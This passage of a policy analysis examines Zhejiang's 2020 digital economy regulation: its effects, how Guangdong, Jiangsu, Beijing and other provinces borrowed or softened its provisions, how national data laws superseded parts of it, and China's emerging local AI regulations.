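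His second objection is more serious. A government that ignores such clauses often breaks no law, so it can apply only the ones that suit its budget. Under Article 48, for instance, Hangzhou could spend billions on digital industries and a poor mountain county very little, and both would comply. 宋 adds that the national legislature can learn little from laws like this, because their few new rules are hard to pick out from the general encouragements.

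He also gives arguments for them. Turning a policy into law gives it authority and makes it more stable, since a new governor can drop a programme by issuing a new document, but removing an article takes a vote of the Standing Committee. Vague wording also leaves local governments room to experiment, and a mistake in one province does less harm than a mistake in national law.

A stable law can become outdated when technology changes quickly, and the Regulation's few lines on AI still date from 2020. The argument for treating the Regulation as an experiment depends on someone checking the results. There is no known inspection or evaluation, so other provinces could copy Zhejiang's wording but had little evidence on whether it worked.

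### Growth and studies of effect

The digital economy's share of Zhejiang's GDP has risen steadily. The 2021 figure comes from China Daily's *Zhejiang's first white paper on development of digital economy released*, and the 2025 figure comes from 夏 and 郑.

| Year | Value added | Share of provincial GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.7 trillion yuan | 43.3% |
| 2021 | 3.6 trillion yuan | 48.6% |
| 2025 | More than 5 trillion yuan | About 55% |

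This trend does not show that the Regulation had any effect. The sector's double-digit growth goes back to at least 2014, long before the vote. Its share of GDP rose by about 2.7 percentage points a year between 2019 and 2021, but by only about 1.6 a year between 2021 and 2025. Growth in the core industries also slowed, from 14.5% in 2019, according to 洪 and 江, to 12.1% in the first three quarters of 2026. The slowdown does not show that the Regulation failed, either, because the pandemic pushed shopping and work online in 2020 and 2021, which probably raised the earlier figures.

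*Can policy advantages be transformed into industrial advantages?* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) examines two kinds of industrial base that Zhejiang set up between 2015 and 2017, one for the "information economy" and one for software. To isolate their effect, it uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in places that got the bases with the change over the same period in places that did not. Using data for 2005 to 2020, it finds that the bases improved the development of the digital economy. Governments tend to choose promising places for such bases, which could exaggerate the estimated effect. The data also end before the Regulation took effect.

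A national study, *基于PSM-DID方法的地方数字经济政策实施成效评估*, covers 337 cities from 2010 to 2021 and matches cities with similar characteristics to reduce selection bias. It found that local digital economy policies raised economic growth, but only after two years, and more in central and western China than in the east, where Zhejiang lies. With the same delay, the Regulation would have had no visible effect before 2023.

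Studies of companies have found mixed results. 刘 and 能 (*数字经济政策能否实现企业数字化转型“提质增速”？*) found that provincial policies from 2011 to 2021 improved the quality of companies' digital transformation but not its speed. The improvement was mainly among small and medium-sized firms and in weaker markets. 李, 韦 and 顾 (*政府引导、政策赋能与企业数字化转型*, 2024) found that digital economy policies helped companies listed on China's stock exchanges to digitalise, and that large, well-run ones often made better use of them. These studies cover plans, subsidies and other policies together, so they cannot isolate the effect of a statute.

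Searches found no quasi-experimental study of the provincial digital economy regulations themselves. Such a study would be difficult because there were soon fewer places without similar regulations to use for comparison. 宋 counts more than 30 regulations on big data or the digital economy in over 20 provinces and cities between 2020 and 2022. Researchers could test the telecoms duty more easily by comparing how many housing projects approved shortly before and shortly after March 2021 included the base-station sites in their plans.

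## How other provinces and national law followed or departed

Guangdong, Henan, Jiangsu, Beijing and other places passed digital economy regulations within two years of Zhejiang's, and the texts are much alike. 宋 writes that Zhejiang's content and layout were a direct model for Henan, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Shanxi. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because provincial drafters also copy the same central documents. For example, Article 28 of Zhejiang's regulation and Article 17 of Guangdong's (广东省人民代表大会常务委员会, *广东省数字经济促进条例*, 2021) both call for transforming industry 全方位、全角度、全链条 ("in all respects, from all angles and along the whole chain"). Xi Jinping had used that phrase in a speech in April 2018, so Guangdong's drafters could have taken it from there.

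Influence is more plausible where two provinces share wording, or an order of chapters, that has no known central source.

### Copied wording

Guangdong and Jiangsu both have articles on trade fairs that closely match Zhejiang's. Zhejiang's Article 54 tells governments to support exhibitions, competitions and forums, build platforms for display, trade, exchange and cooperation, help match supply with demand, and improve companies' ability to open up markets. Guangdong's Article 67 has the same items in the same order. In Jiangsu, Zhejiang's northern neighbour, Article 78 of the *江苏省数字经济促进条例* (江苏省人民代表大会常务委员会, 2022) repeats Zhejiang's article almost word for word.

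A sentence about planning spread to more provinces. Zhejiang's Article 11 requires plans for digital infrastructure to fit those for "municipal works, transport, electricity and public security". Guangdong kept the four items in that order and added that plans for those four areas should take account of the digital economy's needs. Jiangsu adopted Guangdong's addition but moved municipal works to third place. Hunan's 2024 regulation has the addition and Jiangsu's order, judging by the English summary in *Hunan Issues Regulations to Promote Digital Economy*, published by the People's Government of Hunan Province.

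Jiangsu borrowed more than any other province whose text can be compared. Its Article 60, on encouraging companies to open their data, is Zhejiang's Article 21 with the word "orderly" added. Its Article 35 joins a sentence from Guangdong's Article 16 to one from Zhejiang's Article 27. Its Article 19, on telecoms equipment in public places, also combines text from both provinces, but leaves out Zhejiang's ban on entry fees.

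That omission fits a pattern. Legislators in Guangdong, Jiangsu and Beijing mostly dropped or softened the clauses that bind someone:

- All three kept a duty to provide for telecoms facilities in new buildings, but none attached a fine to it.
- Zhejiang's banks "must" support suitable digital projects. Jiangsu and Beijing only encourage them to.
- None of the three lets platforms buy work-injury insurance on its own. Jiangsu and Beijing had less need of such a rule, since the national injury scheme included both of them from July 2022.
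- None lists the conditions for tolerating officials' mistakes. Guangdong tells governments to set up a mechanism, while Jiangsu and Beijing refer to conditions in other rules and say only that an official who meets them "may" be spared.

An official in Nanjing with a half-empty data centre would therefore have to look elsewhere for the conditions, and could still receive a bad assessment after meeting them all.

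Unlike Zhejiang's regulation, Guangdong's requires departments to write work plans for carrying it out and to report regularly to their governments on progress (Article 69). Jiangsu requires audits of digital projects that use public money. Neither rule creates a penalty, but both should leave a record of what officials did.

### Definitions and chapter order

The definitions draw more on central documents. Guangdong's definition describes the digital economy as "a series of economic activities" in which the effective use of information and communication technology drives efficiency and a better economic structure. It comes from a classification that the National Bureau of Statistics issued in May 2021, two months before Guangdong's vote.

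Guangdong's Article 4 uses the bureau's five categories, with the same names. It puts four under digital industrialization: making digital products, providing services for those products, applying digital technology, and running businesses driven by digital "elements" such as data. The fifth, under industrial digitalization, covers efficiency gains that digital technology brings to older industries. Zhejiang's legislators had no such national list in 2020 and left the province to draw up its own.

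Jiangsu and Beijing define the digital economy in identical words. Their definition differs from Zhejiang's mainly in the stated aim, which is to bring "fairness and efficiency" into closer unity rather than to raise efficiency and improve the economic structure. The wording comes from the State Council's five-year plan for the digital economy, published in January 2022. An undated consultation draft of Jiangsu's regulation still used the statistics bureau's definition, so Jiangsu's drafters probably changed it after the plan appeared. A draft from Shantou, a port city in Guangdong, also uses the plan's definition rather than Guangdong's.

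The rest of the plan's definition is very close to Zhejiang's, which is a year older. The State Council's drafters may have borrowed from Zhejiang, or both may have used an earlier central document, but the texts do not show which.

宋 is wrong that Guangdong largely copied the five-year digital economy plan, in format and in its provisions on industry. He dates the plan to January 2022, six months after Guangdong's vote. He also describes Shanghai's data regulation as a response to the plan, although Shanghai passed it in November 2021. Guangdong more likely drew on the general national five-year plan of March 2021. Guangdong's Article 9 lists AI, big data, blockchain, cloud computing and network security as emerging digital industries, and that plan has the same list in the same order.

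His other example of copying is more convincing. He reports that Henan's regulation has basically the same structure and order of articles as Zhejiang's. Henan passed it in December 2021, before the digital economy plan came out, and the plan uses a different order, with industrial digitalization before digital industrialization. If 宋 is right, Henan's legislators very probably worked from Zhejiang's text. But he does not compare the articles side by side, and he was mistaken about Guangdong, so the claim needs checking against Henan's own text.

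*Regulations for Promoting Digital Economy in Beijing* (Standing Committee of Beijing Municipal People's Congress, 2022) follows Zhejiang's order for the first five chapters but shares few of its sentences. It then replaces Zhejiang's chapter on governance with one on smart cities, and has a chapter on security, which also has a section in the national plan. Jiangsu borrowed sentences from Zhejiang's regulation but arranged its chapters differently.

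Hebei, the province around Beijing, included a chapter in its regulation on cooperation with Beijing and Tianjin. According to 宋, the chapter calls for coordinated standards and sites for infrastructure, common technical rules for data, and joint work on industrial digitalization. Zhejiang's regulation covers cooperation with Shanghai, Jiangsu and Anhui in one paragraph of Article 9. However, Hebei cannot bind its neighbours, and Beijing's regulation has only one clause on the region. Since 2023 the Legislation Law has expressly allowed provinces to draft regulations together, which would give regional cooperation a firmer legal basis.

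### Data rights and liability

| | Zhejiang, December 2020 | Guangdong, July 2021 | Jiangsu, May 2022 | Beijing, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 62 | 72 | 85 | 58 |
| First chapters after the general provisions | Infrastructure, data | Digital industries, manufacturing | Technology, infrastructure | Infrastructure, data |
| Who holds public data | State organs and authorised bodies | The same | Also public enterprises and institutions | State organs and authorised bodies |
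| Private interests in data | No new right | Property interests in the results of developing data | Unspecified "rights and interests" | Use of lawfully collected data, and interests in data products |
| Liability | A chapter, with one fine of its own | One article, no new fine | One article, no new fine | No general article |

Under Jiangsu's definition, the city bus operator's trip records would have been public data from the start.

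Guangdong went furthest on private data. Article 40 of its regulation protects the property interests that arise when someone develops lawfully obtained data, and allows those interests to be traded. It avoids the problem Shenzhen's legislators had met because it covers the results of the work and does not declare anyone the owner of the data itself. The article does not apply where national law or a contract provides otherwise.

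Article 20 of Beijing's regulation lists what a company may do with data it has lawfully collected, including storing, using and deleting it. The city also lets people hold interests in digital models of buildings and infrastructure, with the owners' consent where the law requires it. Article 43 is stricter for contractors that build government information systems, which must hand over the source code and data as the rules require and may not keep or use public data without permission.

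### How national rules overtook the Regulation

China's Data Security Law came into force on 1 September 2021 and its Personal Information Protection Law on 1 November, both within eight months of Zhejiang's regulation. Zhejiang's legislators had expected them, since the national legislature had published drafts of both in 2020. The Regulation already referred to national law on data security, personal information and penalties, so the new laws did not require an amendment.

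National laws also added penalties for neglecting some of the regulation's duties. Article 22 of the regulation requires data to be kept secure but sets no fine. Under the Data Security Law, a company that neglects this duty faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and up to 2 million if it refuses to correct the problem or causes a large leak. Serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

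Since November 2021, the national law on personal information has also given people the right to ask whoever handles their personal information, including state organs, to correct it. Article 20 of the Regulation does not include this right. The State Council's regulation on government data sharing, which took effect in August 2025, now also governs sharing between departments and outranks Zhejiang's rules.

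The central authorities have issued a policy on data rights but no statute. In December 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published twenty measures on basic data institutions. Under these measures, different parties can have separate rights to hold the same data, to process and use it, and to run a business with the resulting products. The policy avoids the question of who owns the data, which had divided legal scholars for years.

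宋 stresses that the policy has no legal force, so a company cannot base a lawsuit on it. Provinces have turned it into local law in their own words. Hunan's regulation sets out the three rights, though the English summary calls the first "ownership", almost certainly a mistranslation of the Chinese term for holding. 宋 finds the rights worded in several different ways elsewhere, citing regulations in Xiamen, Liaoning and Jilin. A company that buys data in one province and sells products in another may therefore find its rights described differently in each.

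The next step may be national registration. According to 王 (2026), in *《2026年数字经济发展工作要点》印发*, the National Data Administration, the central agency for data policy, promised in its 2026 work plan to speed up work on a unified system for registering property rights in data. It is unclear how this would affect the certificates that Zhejiang's intellectual property office has already issued.

### One national law or more local experiment

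In the same work plan, the administration promises to advance the Digital Economy Promotion Law, which the national legislature included in its five-year legislative plan in 2023. The promise does not mean that a vote is near, because the legislature's programme for the year, 全国人大常委会 (2026), does not list the law among the 15 bills for further reading, the 19 for a first reading, or the bills in preparation. The programme dates from December 2025 and was revised on 20 April 2026, a month before news of the administration's promise. The legislature can still add bills during the year. Searches found no published draft.

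The main argument for a national law is that data is worth more when companies can combine it across provinces. 宋 describes local governments that try to attract data from elsewhere while keeping their own from leaving, and calls this "data localism". Online platforms also operate nationwide, so a breach of privacy or an abuse of market power seldom stays within one province. Central policy is moving in this direction. Fan (2026) reports in *'Digital China' the priority for 2026* that a unified national data market is one of the administration's aims for 2026.

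When seven technology companies met the head of China's data regulator in August 2026, participants asked for common data standards and shared infrastructure, among other things, according to MLex's *China data regulator weighs industry proposals on AI, data infrastructure* (2026). A ministry can issue standards without waiting for the legislature, but property rights in data need a national law.

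One argument for local experiment comes from 宋, who says provincial trials make laws easier to draft and spread, and limit the harm from mistakes. He cites as useful Liaoning's big-data regulation, which promotes common data standards within the province, and Shenzhen's, which requires trading platforms to provide a secure and traceable environment. Another argument is that provinces differ so much in wealth and industry that one set of support measures would suit few of them.

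Experiments are continuing. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Implementation Plan for the National Pilot Zone for Digital Economy New Development* (2026) sets a goal of "remarkable results" in the city's pilot zone by 2028 and calls for new institutions to guide innovation.

宋 would divide the work by subject. The centre would define the main concepts, settle rights in data and regulate trade in it, while provinces would handle industrial digitalization, digital government and their own support measures. The proposal is sensible, but he first writes that the rules for sorting data by type and sensitivity depend entirely on national law, and later assigns them to the provinces. The Data Security Law already addresses this by setting up a national system of classes, under which regions and ministries draw up their own lists of important data.

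Under this division, most of Zhejiang's regulation would stay in force, because most of its articles concern local government. But the drafting would still be vague if the national law also only required officials to "promote" and "support".

### Separate laws for AI

Local legislators have also begun to write separate regulations for AI. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, mainly to support the industry. A second wave came in 2026. By mid-October, drafts in Jiangsu, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached a first reading and Guangzhou's was close to a third, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a survey by the state news magazine 瞭望. Guangdong and Hangzhou had published drafts for comment and expected to submit them soon.

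Hangzhou's draft comes from the city's planning department, and residents could comment until 27 August. Its chapter on open-source software and models covers developer communities, foundations, licences and compliance checks (黄, 2026, *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*). The draft also promotes the production and use of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill their services, and supports "one-person companies".

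The draft is much more specific about risk than Zhejiang's 2020 text. According to 瞭望, providers of generative AI would have to take technical steps against illegal content. Suppliers of algorithms would have to assess the algorithms' fairness and explain their basic principles and limits to users. Officials who use AI to help make public decisions would have to disclose its main parameters and keep a record. The draft also targets employers who use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs.

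Jiangsu's draft goes further on explanations. If an algorithmic decision in public administration, healthcare, finance or justice could affect someone's rights, the provider would have to give that person an understandable explanation on request.

Under Hangzhou's draft, the cloud company that sells a textile model would have to tell the mill what the model cannot do reliably. If a wrong dye recipe still ruined the cloth, it would be unclear who pays. Experts and local legislators told 瞭望 that liability for harm from AI and intellectual property in training data both need national rules. Hangzhou's draft, though, proposes "flexible" supervision that would moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted works in training. But the national Copyright Law governs fair use, and a city cannot create a new exception to it.

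Shenzhen's legislature inspected how officials had applied the city's AI regulation, which requires them to publish lists of possible uses for AI. The legislature found that officials sometimes published more uses than they put into practice, and recommended changes that the city government adopted.

China still has no national AI law. Caixin reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. He also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI. The national legislature's programme for 2026 lists "the healthy development of AI" as a subject for research and drafting but gives no date for a reading. That puts AI ahead of the Digital Economy Promotion Law, which the programme does not mention.
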